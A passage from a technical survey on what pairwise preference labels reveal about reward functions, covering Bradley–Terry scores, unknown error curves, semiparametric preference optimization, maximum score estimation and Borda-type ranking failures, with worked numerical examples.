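Complete answers are more like the trajectories in Theorem 3.9, where potential shaping can change the rewards of individual steps. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, except for −Φ of the first state. If Φ equals k in every starting state, all returns fall by k and every comparison stays the same. This k corresponds to the single constant that remains unknown when raters compare answers across prompts. The rewards of steps that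 the agent can never reach also stay unknown.

When rewards are summed across steps, errorless comparisons can reveal more than order. One environment in the proof of Theorem 3.10 has an action worth 1 and another worth 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the other once, and a rater who reports the tie reveals the ratio between the two rewards. In a second environment, the first step earns a positive reward and later steps earn nothing, so the comparisons show only that the first reward is positive. Rewards for separate answers to a prompt are not summed, so errorless raters would reveal only the order of the answers.

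Skalse and colleagues caution that noisy comparisons reveal the sizes of reward gaps only because of the precise form of the noise. The amount of noise also matters. Xing gives the Fisher information that one label carries about the gap, when β is known, as β²p(1 − p). For a fixed gap Δ, this is close to zero when raters almost never err, because p(1 − p) is close to zero, and when they choose almost at random, because β is close to zero. It peaks when βΔ is about 2.4, where raters pick the worse answer about 8% of the time.

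### Unanimous raters

Unanimous votes make the fitted gap infinite, as a single label does, even when the true gap is moderate. At a gap of 4, 98.2% of raters pick the better answer, so twenty raters are unanimous about 70% of the time. Unanimous votes give only a lower limit on the gap. With twenty raters, a gap below 1.8 would produce them less than 5% of the time, but gaps of 4, 10 and 100 all fit them well.

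For larger sets of answers, Bong and Rinaldo give a condition for finite scores that goes back to Zermelo and to Ford (1957). The condition is that, for every way of splitting the answers into two groups, some answer in each group has beaten an answer in the other. Suppose A wins all ten comparisons with B, and B wins six out of ten with C. Neither B nor C has beaten A, so A's score goes to infinity, while the gap between B and C stays at 0.41.

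A preference dataset that uses each answer once fails this condition, because a chosen answer never loses a comparison. Pooling similar answers can still keep a reward model's scores finite. But if some combination of features ranks every chosen answer above its rejected partner, increasing all the score differences always lowers the loss, so the scores keep growing until training stops. The later reductions in loss are small. Widening a gap from 5 to 10 lowers the loss on that pair by less than 0.007.

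Adding half a vote to each side keeps the estimated gap finite when the votes are unanimous, as Xing does when estimating log-odds between chatbots. Twenty votes out of twenty then give a gap of log(20.5/0.5), or 3.7, and two hundred out of two hundred give 6.0. But the number of votes alone determines these estimates.

### When Bradley–Terry scores exist

Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain of answers, so log-odds add. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, the log-odds are 1.10 and 0.69. They sum to 1.79, which gives odds of 6 to 1 for A over C. Xing proves that some set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If raters preferred A to C at only 4 to 1, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A would sum to 0.41, and no scores would fit.

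Testing this requires loops of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. A dataset that uses each answer in only one comparison has no loops, so separate scores for the answers could match any choice probabilities between 0 and 1. Bradley–Terry then restricts the data only through the features that answers share.

Chatbot rankings contain loops. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log-odds unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The departure from Bradley–Terry is small. After correcting for sampling noise, using scores instead of the true choice probabilities loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with the one bit carried by a fair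 coin flip. The votes pool many users and prompts, which can create loops even if each user's choices on each prompt fit the model.

Pukdee and colleagues state the condition in terms of how the data arise. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record has prompt x, chosen answer y and rejected answer y′. Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair of answers in the data,

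P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

The left side is the odds that raters prefer y to y′. In words, these odds must be a ratio of two numbers, one for each answer, and the logarithm of an answer's number is its reward. The condition holds whenever the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻ are independent given the prompt:

P(x, y⁺, y⁻) = P(x) · p₊(y⁺ | x) · p₋(y⁻ | x)

The reward is then log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ), which measures how much more common an answer is among chosen answers than among rejected ones. Suppose answer A makes up 50% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones, and answer B makes up 20% and 40%. The ratios are 5 and 0.5, so A beats B at odds of 10 to 1 and the reward gap is log 10 ≈ 2.3.

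Independence is sufficient but not necessary for choice probabilities to fit Bradley–Terry, although Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever the probabilities fit, some independent dataset would have the same ones. Developers can create independence, for example by using one generator for good answers and another for bad ones. The scores then measure how typical an answer is of the good generator. If that generator uses more bullet points than the other, bullet points will raise an answer's score whether or not they make it better.

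If people or models produced each chosen answer in a dataset by editing the rejected one, that is a warning sign, because the two answers depend on each other. If Bradley–Terry does not fit, training still returns scores, but they are only the model's closest approximation.

### Margin and connectivity

With limited data, the fitted gaps contain estimation error. The model still orders two answers correctly if the error in their gap is smaller than the gap itself. Pukdee and colleagues call the gap the margin and bound the error using a second quantity, connectivity.

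Connectivity, written λ, is the lowest value of a ratio over all pairs of reward functions that the model could represent. The numerator is the mean squared difference between the two functions' predicted gaps on the training comparisons, and the denominator is the variance of their disagreement across test answers to the same prompt. If λ is near zero, two reward functions can almost agree on the training comparisons and still disagree about the test answers. For a fixed list of items, λ measures how well the comparisons connect the items. It would be low if two large groups of answers were joined by only one rarely repeated comparison.

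If the model class contains the true reward, then with high probability, for any threshold k above zero,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a gap of at least k) − C / (k²λ)

Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly. C depends on the model's flexibility and falls as the number of labels grows. It also includes a factor that grows with the largest score the model is allowed to give, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps. Raising that limit from 1 to 3 makes the factor about 43 times larger.

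Experiments on 16 artificial items agreed with the theory. Spacing the rewards evenly, without changing their order, made learning more accurate, especially with few labels. Making the rejected answers extremely good or extremely bad reduced connectivity. Accuracy was poor wherever connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different real dataset. For each model, they fitted a linear layer to fixed embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from 2024. They tested all four on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of instructions and answers, using labels from a separate reward model.

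| Training data | Average fitted margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, so they cover fewer of the distinctions that matter in the test and have lower connectivity. SHP has smaller margins than either but higher connectivity, and its model is more accurate. UltraFeedback has the largest margins and fairly high connectivity, and its model is the most accurate.

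Four datasets are weak evidence for a theory with two explanatory quantities, and both measurements are questionable. A margin of 10, if read as log-odds, means that raters pick the worse answer about once in 22,000 judgements, which is implausible for human preferences. The linear layer has about 4,000 weights for 10,000 labels, so it can probably separate most chosen answers from rejected ones and inflate the scores, as happens when raters are unanimous. Connectivity should be 1 when training and test comparisons come from the same distribution, but the estimate for UltraFeedback is 0.0009. The simpler explanation, that training data work better when they are similar to the test data, accounts for much of the pattern.

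### The precision of large gaps

Even with many labels on one pair and a known logistic curve, large gaps are hard to measure. With n independent labels and β = 1, the standard error of the fitted gap is approximately

1 / √( n p (1 − p) )

The information in one label is p(1 − p). Bong and Rinaldo write this as 1/(e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2))², so it shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−Δ) once the gap Δ is large.

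| True gap | Expected votes for the worse answer, out of 1,000 | Standard error with 1,000 labels | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.06 | 400 |
| 1 | 269 | 0.07 | 510 |
| 2 | 119 | 0.10 | 950 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.24 | 5,700 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 41,000 |

At a gap of 6, the estimate depends on the few votes for the worse answer. One such vote gives a fitted gap of 6.9, two give 6.2 and five give 5.3. About 8% of the time, there are no such votes and the fitted gap is infinite. A few careless votes for the worse answer would pull the estimate well below the true value.

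Comparing two answers through an intermediate one is much more efficient than comparing them directly. Suppose a third answer is 3 below the better one and 3 above the worse one. Using 500 labels for each of these two comparisons and adding the fitted gaps gives a standard error of 0.30, compared with 0.64 for the direct comparison. A reward model gains in a similar way when features link very good and very bad answers to many answers in between. But the sum equals the true gap only if log-odds add up across comparisons, so an error in the assumed curve would distort the estimate however many labels the raters supplied.

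## What is recovered when the error curve is unknown but shared by all pairs

The logistic curve is a convenient guess about how raters err. A weaker assumption lets the link function F be any increasing function, provided it is the same for every pair, so that pairs with equal reward gaps have equal choice probabilities.

Suppose 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 88% prefer C to D. Without knowing F, we can't turn either percentage into a reward gap. But F is increasing, so the gap between C and D must be larger than the gap between A and B. We can rank all the reward gaps this way from their choice probabilities.

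They may allow more than one set of rewards. Suppose that other rewards, combined with another link function G, produce the same choice probabilities. If a pair's true gap is Δ, its alternative gap Δ′ must satisfy G(Δ′) = F(Δ), so

Δ′ = G⁻¹(F(Δ)) = m(Δ)

The map m is increasing because F and G are increasing, and it is the same for every pair. The choice probabilities therefore determine the reward gaps up to an increasing map.

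Knowing the rewards only up to an increasing map is much less informative, because it gives only their order. For example, squaring rewards of 3, 2 and 0 keeps their order but makes the upper gap larger than the lower one. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the best answer to the middle one and 88% prefer the middle one to the worst. Under any increasing link function, the lower gap must then be the larger one, which fits the original rewards and rules out their squares.

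Economists make a similar distinction. In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call a utility function ordinal if any increasing transformation of it would serve equally well, and cardinal if this is true only of transformations that multiply it by a positive factor and add a constant.

### From the order of the gaps to their ratios

Ranking reward gaps by size can determine their ratios, because gaps add. Let A, B and C be answers to one prompt, with a gap of u between A and B and a gap of v between B and C, so the gap between A and C is u + v.

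1. The gap between A and C is u + v. In the alternative rewards, the three gaps are m(u), m(v) and m(u + v).
2. The alternative gaps are also differences between rewards, so the one between A and C must equal m(u) + m(v).
3. Therefore m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and few increasing functions satisfy it. Squaring, for example, fails because it turns gaps of 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9, and the first two no longer add up to the third.

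Now suppose that the gaps fill an interval around zero and that the equation holds throughout it. Setting u = v gives m(2v) = 2m(v), and adding v repeatedly gives m(kv) = k·m(v) for any whole number k, as long as kv stays inside the interval. Replacing v with v/k gives m(v/k) = m(v)/k, so m(qv) = q·m(v) for every fraction q. The same holds for irrational multiples, because m is increasing and its value at an irrational multiple lies between its values at fractional multiples just above and just below. So m(v) = av for some positive number a.

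Every set of rewards that fits the choice probabilities therefore has gaps that are a times the true ones. The positive factor a, which is the same for the whole dataset, remains unknown, as does the usual constant for each prompt. The link function is also known except for its width, since G(aΔ) = F(Δ). With unlimited labels, we could therefore check whether raters follow the logistic curve.

With a rich enough set of answers and unlimited labels, we can recover as much about the rewards when the shared error curve is unknown as when we know it is logistic with unknown sensitivity β. Assuming a logistic shape therefore helps only when answers or labels are scarce.

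### Why three answers are not enough

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a middling answer to a poor one, 70% prefer a good answer to the middling one, and 80% prefer the good answer to the poor one. The table shows three candidate sets of rewards, each listed from the poor answer to the good one.

| Rewards | Gap of the 60% pair | Gap of the 70% pair | Gap of the 80% pair | Fits some link function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
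| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |

The last row fails because a gap of 2 would have a lower choice probability than a gap of 1. The other two rows both work, but the upper gap is twice the lower one in one row and three times the lower one in the other. Bradley–Terry fits none of the rows exactly, since it predicts 77.8% for the last pair instead of 80%.

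If the poor answer has reward 0 and the good one has reward 1, the middling answer's reward can be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. The same range follows from the inequalities for three alternatives in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958).

A fourth answer narrows the range for the middling answer's reward, w. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the new answer to the middling one. The new answer is then as far above the middling one as the middling one is above the poor one, so its reward is 2w. If more than 60% of raters prefer the good answer to the new one, 1 − 2w is larger than w, so w is below 1/3. If fewer than 60% do, w is between 1/3 and 1/2.

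Smaller steps would give a finer measurement. Suppose 51% of raters prefer the answer at each step to the one below it. If one reward gap spans at least 10 steps but fewer than 11, and another spans at least 23 but fewer than 24, the ratio of the gaps is between 10/24 and 11/23, or 0.42 and 0.48. But it takes about 10,000 votes on a single pair to distinguish 51% from 50% by two standard errors. In practice, a model has to pool comparisons across pairs, as a Bradley–Terry fit does.

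### The theory of utility differences

Economists debated comparisons of this kind long before they were used to train chatbots. Baccelli and Mongin recount that in 1909 Vilfredo Pareto considered whether a consumer could tell which of two changes would be more satisfying, and dismissed such judgements as too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took up the idea in 1934, and Franz Alt soon gave a sound proof that comparisons of differences can yield a utility function. But the evidence for these comparisons was introspective, and R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that acts of choice could not express them.

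Choice probabilities resolve Allen's objection, at least if people choose inconsistently. Let P(a, b) be the probability of choosing a over b. Davidson and Marschak call u a utility function if u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) exactly when P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d). This means that the same increasing link function maps utility differences to choice probabilities for every pair. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, calls this a strong utility representation.

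The definition has a testable consequence, the quadruple condition: if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). This follows because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) can be rearranged as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). For three alternatives, the condition implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if at least half of choices favour a over b, and at least half favour b over c, then the share favouring a over c is at least as large as each of those shares. Davidson and Marschak tested this simpler property using choices between wagers.

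The best-known theorem about such representations comes from the economist Gérard Debreu, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). As Davidson and Marschak report it, a utility function exists under three conditions:

- There are no missing alternatives. If P(b, a) is at least q and P(c, a) is at most q, some alternative d has P(d, a) exactly equal to q.
- The quadruple condition holds.
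- P(x, z) depends continuously on P(x, y) and P(y, z).

The function is then unique up to an added constant and a positive factor. Debreu's conditions also guarantee that rewards exist, which the functional-equation argument assumes.

Davidson and Marschak exclude choice probabilities of 0 and 1. Someone might always prefer six cents to five, and always prefer a large sum of money to nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the definition would wrongly make the two differences in utility equal. Uniform label flips would also make different gaps look equal, because every pair with a positive gap has the same choice probability. With occasional lapses of attention, the choice probability still rises with the gap, even though it levels off below 100%. Given unlimited labels, one could therefore recover the ratios of the gaps without knowing about the lapses.

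### Estimation without a known curve

In the 1980s, econometricians developed ways to estimate such models from individual choices. In their semiparametric models, a weighted sum of known features corresponds to the reward, and the shape of the link function is left unspecified. Stephen Cosslett's 1983 method finds the weights and the increasing link function that together make the observed choices most likely. Aaron Han's 1987 method finds the weights that best rank positive outcomes above negative ones, without estimating the link function.

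An unknown curve need not reduce precision much. In simulations in Klein and Spady (1993), *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, their estimator was only modestly less efficient than maximum likelihood with a known error distribution. It also attains the theoretical limit on precision for methods that do not assume a shape for the curve. However, Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund (2025), who propose an easier version in *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, report that researchers have found the original very difficult to implement and poor in small samples.

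Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, extends these methods from a short list of weights to whole language models. The developer wants the highest average reward, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from a reference model. The ideal model π* has the same form as in KL-regularised training, with probabilities proportional to π_ref(y | x)·e^(r/λ), where π_ref is the reference model and λ takes whatever value uses up the allowed divergence. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

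r(x, y) = λ log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + c(x)

Here c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers. The reward gap is λt, where t is the difference between the two log ratios. If the ideal model makes the cautious ibuprofen answer three times as likely as the reference model does, and the short answer 1.5 times as likely, then t is log 2, or 0.69. The choice probability is

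P(first answer preferred) = F(λt) = Ψ(t)

Since F is unknown, λ is absorbed into the new unknown curve Ψ. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the prompt and answers affect the choice only through one number, the index t. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, uses the same formula with the logistic curve as Ψ. Kallus either estimates Ψ or uses methods that don't require it.

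### Kallus's identification theorem

The theorem requires that, for every model training could produce, every value u within the range of its index, and every sufficiently small v, some prompt has three answers with an index of u between the first and second and v between the second and third. All three pairs must be possible in the data. Then any model that reproduces the choice probabilities, under any increasing curve, implies the true rewards up to a constant for each prompt and one factor shared by all prompts.

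The proof uses the functional equation. Kallus first establishes additivity for small v, then extends it to larger values by splitting them into small steps. Each prompt has only finitely many answers in this setup, so filling an interval requires gaps from many prompts, which can be combined because all prompts share one curve. Each prompt must have at least three possible answers, because two cannot form a chain of comparisons.

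A dataset with one labelled pair per prompt can satisfy the condition, because the theorem is about all pairs that could occur, including those missing from the sample. But text is discrete, so actual reward gaps never fill an interval. In practice, we can only hope that they lie close enough together to determine the ratios approximately.

Another theorem shows that the trained model is close to the ideal one if its implied rewards are close to the true ones after the best rescaling and shift. The missing scale doesn't matter here because the fixed divergence budget compensates for it. Both results assume that the model class contains the ideal model. Kallus warns that if it doesn't, the three training methods may produce different approximations.

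### Three ways to train without the curve

Profiled SPO (PSPO) follows Cosslett. For a candidate language model, it computes the index of every labelled pair and sorts the pairs by index. It then fits the best non-decreasing curve to the labels, averaging neighbours wherever the labels go down. For example, if 1 means the rater chose the first answer, sorted labels of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. PSPO selects the candidate whose fitted curve makes the labels most likely. In practice, it alternates between refitting the curve and adjusting the language model. Kallus proves that PSPO converges to the ideal model but does not give a rate of convergence. The loss is not smooth and is hard to optimise.

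Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) follows Klein and Spady. For each pair, it estimates the choice probability at that pair's index value by averaging the labels of pairs with similar values, ideally excluding the pair itself. It then adjusts the language model to make the labels more likely under these estimates. Errors in the estimated curve affect the final model only through second-order terms, so a moderately accurate curve is enough. But the method doesn't require the curve to rise, so a model with all its rewards reversed would fit equally well. Kallus resolves this by checking after training whether the first answer is chosen more often when the index is higher.

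Ranking SPO (RSPO) follows Han and works with pairs of comparisons. Let s be the index of the chosen answer over the rejected one, which is negative when the model disagrees with the rater. If the link function treats both positions alike, RSPO maximises the share of pairs for which s₁ + s₂ is positive. A disagreement with s = −0.5 can therefore be offset by an agreement with s = 2, but not by one with s = 0.2. The objective favours models whose disagreements occur where their gaps are small, so the model learns about the sizes of the gaps as well as their signs.

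The ranking objective jumps between values and has no useful gradient. Kallus replaces it with the smooth loss log(1 + e^(−(s₁ + s₂))), which reintroduces a logistic curve. The exact theorem does not cover this smooth loss.

The guarantees also differ in how much data they require. For one class of flexible models, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for exact RSPO, where n is the number of labels. Halving the bound would take about 16 times as many labels with OSPO and about 4,000 times as many with exact RSPO. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may be smaller.

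### The two experiments

Kallus first tested the methods on artificial data. Each prompt was a list of 20 random numbers with 10 possible answers, and a randomly chosen neural network determined the true rewards. Simulated raters followed the curve

½σ(4(Δ − s)) + ½σ(4(Δ + s))

where s is now a shift that controls the departure from the logistic curve. It is as if half the raters leaned towards the first answer by s and the other half leaned towards the second by the same amount. At a shift of 1.5, raters do little better than chance below a gap of 1 and improve sharply above it.

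| Reward gap | Choice probability, shift 0 | Choice probability, shift 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 50.9% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 56.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94.0% |

Kallus ran the experiment 1,000 times, with 1,000 labelled pairs in each run, and compared the methods' average reward at a KL divergence of 0.2. All the methods did well at a shift of 0. DPO and RSPO got worse as the shift grew, although small shifts affected RSPO less. OSPO did best throughout. PSPO had a lower reward than OSPO but was almost unaffected by the shift. The simulation applies one curve to every pair, so these results are good evidence that the approach can work when that condition holds.

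The language-model experiment was much smaller. Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model, wrote two answers of at most 128 tokens to each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model, rather than a human, scored the answers. Kallus rescaled the score differences to a standard deviation of 1 and simulated the labels from a shifted curve like the one above, but without the factor of 4.

Training lasted 25 updates with 16 comparisons each, so it used at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. Kallus ran four replications and scored the results on 64 prompts from the same pool, using the reward model that generated the labels. The methods performed similarly with logistic raters. DPO fell behind as the curve departed from logistic, and RSPO was the most stable of the new methods. OSPO and PSPO were noisy, even with 5% of the logistic curve mixed in to stabilise them. Kallus recommends reading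 the results qualitatively.

Removing the factor of 4 also makes the effect of a given shift much smaller. At a shift of 1.5, the log-odds per unit of reward gap rise only from 0.60 at a gap of 0.5 to 0.68 at a gap of 2. Over most of the data, these raters are almost indistinguishable from logistic raters with a lower sensitivity, which changes little except the scale. Larger shifts better test whether a method can handle an unfamiliar curve.

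### Raters of different skill and topics of different difficulty

Differences in skill are harmless if every pair gets its raters at random from the same pool. Suppose half the raters have β = 0.5 and the other half have β = 2. The choice probability is the average of σ(0.5Δ) and σ(2Δ), which increases with the gap and is the same function for every pair. It is 75.2% at a gap of 1 and 85.7% at a gap of 2. On a logistic curve, doubling the gap would double the log-odds, but here they rise only from 1.11 to 1.79, which makes the larger gap look 1.6 times the smaller one. A method that doesn't assume the curve's shape can recover the correct ratio of 2.

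The recovered gaps can be wrong when rater skill varies by topic. If experts with β = 2 judge medical answers and crowdworkers with β = 1 judge poems, 88% of raters pick the better answer at a medical gap of 1 and at a poetry gap of 2. Assuming a shared curve would treat these two gaps as equal. Differences in difficulty have the same effect even with identical raters, for example if they are twice as sensitive to gaps between short factual answers as to gaps between long proofs. Assigning raters at random does not remove the effect of difficulty.

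Comparisons within prompts cannot reveal that the two topics have different error curves, because doubling all the medical rewards makes a single curve fit both topics perfectly. Ratios of reward gaps within each topic are still correct, but each topic has its own unknown scale. Having experts and crowdworkers judge the same pairs would show how their sensitivities compare, but not how difficult the topics are, because the choice probabilities would still depend on topic difficulty and gap size only through their product.

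Curves with different shapes are easier to detect. If raters pick the better answer at most 95% of the time on medical questions and at most 80% of the time on poems, no rescaling of rewards can turn one curve into the other. A developer could estimate a curve for each topic and compare them, if both topics include pairs with large gaps.

The premise also fails if difficulty varies between pairs within a topic. Kallus points out that a shared curve requires the raters' noise to be independent of the pair. Suppose two answers about ibuprofen differ only in the dose, 200 mg or 2,000 mg, and just 60% of raters correctly choose 200 mg. Under a shared curve, this pair would have a smaller reward gap than any pair with a 73% majority. Other comparisons could reveal the error. If 95% of raters prefer the 200 mg answer to a third answer, and 95% prefer the third answer to the 2,000 mg one, then a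 shared increasing curve implies that at least 95% prefer 200 mg in the direct comparison (strong stochastic transitivity), so no set of rewards can produce the observed 60%.

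## What is recovered when noise differs from pair to pair

The ibuprofen doses are a problem only because a shared link function maps every 60% majority to a small reward gap. The gap may instead be large and the comparison hard, since the two texts differ in a single number. We can allow for this by giving each pair its own link function. Each function must still rise with the gap and equal 1/2 at a gap of zero, so the only remaining assumption is that raters are right more often than wrong.

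If the noise varied only between prompts, as in the model of *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, the labels would still identify the ratio of two reward gaps for the same prompt. When every pair has its own noise curve, the labels no longer identify these ratios.

### Why only the order is left

Take any other reward function that puts the answers in the same order. On a pair with choice probability p, its gap Δ′ has the same sign as the true gap. Now give that pair a logistic curve with sensitivity

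β′ = log( p / (1 − p) ) / Δ′

The numerator and denominator have the same sign, so β′ is positive, and σ(β′Δ′) equals p. Repeating this for every pair reproduces all the data.

When three answers have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and β is 1, a curve shared by all pairs rules out the squared rewards, 9, 4 and 0. Those rewards do fit the labels if each pair can have its own curve, with sensitivities of 0.2 for the top two answers, 0.5 for the bottom two and 0.33 for the best and worst. With pair-specific curves, the labels therefore identify only the sign of each gap, not its size.

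The assumption that raters are usually right on every pair is still testable. If it holds, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The absence of cycles is a much weaker condition than strong stochastic transitivity, and the ibuprofen example satisfies it.

### Manski's median condition

The economist Charles Manski analysed this situation for individual choices, beginning with *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* (1975). Suppose a rater perceives the gap as Δ + ε and picks the first answer when the sum is positive. Manski assumes that ε has a median of zero for every pair, so the noise is equally likely to favour either answer, but its width and shape can change from pair to pair. The rater then picks the first answer with probability above one half when Δ is positive and below one half when Δ is negative, as Manski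 and Thompson explain in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation* (1985).

The maximum score estimator relies only on raters being right more than half the time on each pair. A candidate reward function gains a point for each label it agrees with and loses a point for each label it contradicts, and the estimator picks the candidate with the most points. On a pair where 60% of raters are right, a candidate gains an average of 0.2 points per label if it orders the pair correctly and loses 0.2 if it doesn't. With unlimited labels, no candidate can score higher than one that orders every pair correctly.

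Kallus considers the same condition for language models and finds the same limit, that any index with the right signs fits equally well. He thinks training on signs could still be useful because the language model would be optimised for a reward that ranks answers correctly. But rewards that rank answers the same way can lead to different trained models.

### Why linear rewards reveal relative weights

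Suppose the reward is 2 × accuracy + 1 × brevity. If one answer is one point more accurate than another but 1.9 points less brief, it is slightly better, and a majority of raters prefers it. If it is 2.1 points less brief, a majority prefers the other answer. The majority switches where two points of brevity offset one point of accuracy, so the switching point gives the ratio of the weights, however noisy the raters are on either side.

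Once we know the relative weights, we also know the ratios of all the reward gaps. This extra information comes from assuming that the reward is linear, so it doesn't contradict the previous argument. The function e^(2 × accuracy + brevity) ranks all answers the same way as the linear reward 2 × accuracy + brevity and fits the same labels, but its gaps are very different. Kallus notes that any class flexible enough to add local bumps to a reward function loses the scale in this way. Neural reward models are usually that flexible.

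Finding the true trade-off also requires pairs that test trade-offs close to it. Manski and Thompson give sufficient conditions: the features are not redundant, and at least one of them varies continuously over an unlimited range. If features take only a few values, the labels may only narrow the weights to a range. For example, if accuracy and brevity are scored from 1 to 5, a true ratio of 1.8 could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2, because no pair tests a ratio between those two values.

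Exact ties also cause a problem for maximum score. If the true ratio is 2, an answer that is one point more accurate and two points less brief ties with its rival. The 50% choice probability would reveal the ratio exactly, but in any sample one answer is likely to be chosen slightly more often, and maximum score treats that as a real majority. Even in very large samples, it returns a range of either 1.5 to 2 or 2 to 3, depending on which answer happens to be chosen more often. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026) prove in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* that this kind of failure can occur, and they propose keeping only the values that appear in more than half of repeated samples.

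Manski and Thompson compared maximum score with a logistic fit on simulated yes-or-no data, running 1,000 trials per setting. When the noise grew rapidly with the explanatory variable, the logistic fit's typical error was 1.1 to 5.2 times that of maximum score, and in one setting it got the sign of the variable's effect wrong. When the noise was uniform, maximum score's error was 1.2 to 2.0 times the logistic fit's. Maximum score's error also shrinks slowly, as n^(−1/3) according to a later result that Kallus cites, so halving it takes eight times as many labels instead of the usual four.

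### An order that Bradley–Terry loses

Let A be a long, correct proof that few raters can check, B a short argument with a small flaw, and C a short argument with an obvious mistake. A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 51% of the time, B to C 99% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, so we can recover the full order from the labels.

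Noise that differs between answers is enough to produce these numbers. Fang and colleagues use a Gaussian model in which each answer has its own noise level. In that model, rewards of 3.65, 3.29 and 0 fit the numbers if the noise in judging A is about 14 times as large as the noise in judging B or C.

Now fit Bradley–Terry scores to 100 comparisons of each pair.

| Pair | Share preferring the first answer | Share predicted by the fit |
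|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | 36% |
| B against C | 99% | 84% |
| A against C | 60% | 75% |

The fitted scores are 1.67 for B, 1.09 for A and 0 for C, so the fit puts B first. This follows from the number of wins:

1. A wins 51 + 60 = 111 comparisons, B wins 49 + 99 = 148, and C wins 1 + 40 = 41.
2. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.
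3. If A scored at least as high as B, the model would predict at least as many wins for A against every opponent, and so at least as many in total. But A has 37 fewer wins than B, so B must score higher.

Step 3 works for any strictly increasing link function, as *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out, but Step 2 is specific to the logistic loss. Voting theorists call an average win rate against the alternatives a Borda score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the connection between this score and Bradley–Terry back to Zermelo, and describes how a fit with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores.

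B leads because it beats C easily, which is irrelevant to whether A is better than B. B could not lead if all pairs shared one error curve and were compared equally often. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that ranking by average win rate gives the true order under strong stochastic transitivity. In this example, that condition would require at least 99% of raters to prefer A to C.

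*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls an answer that wins a majority against every other answer, as A does, a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF does not always select such an answer. There is a case for choosing B if raters differ in taste, since Borda scores favour broadly acceptable answers, but choosing B is a mistake if raters are trying to judge which argument is correct.

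Maximum score gets this example right. The order A, B, C agrees with 51 + 99 + 60 = 210 of the 300 labels, and the order B, A, C agrees with 208. A developer who checked the two orders against raters' choices would see only a small difference in accuracy, 70.0% versus 69.3%.

Changing how often each pair is compared can also restore the order. In this example, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A first only if raters compare A with B more than 19.5 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitable weights in the loss can make the fitted order follow pairwise majorities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a theorem that, without such weights, a fit restricted to linear rewards can miss the majority order even when some linear reward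 would produce it, and can reverse a pair on which every rater agrees. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry and other standard convex losses.

### Order consistency

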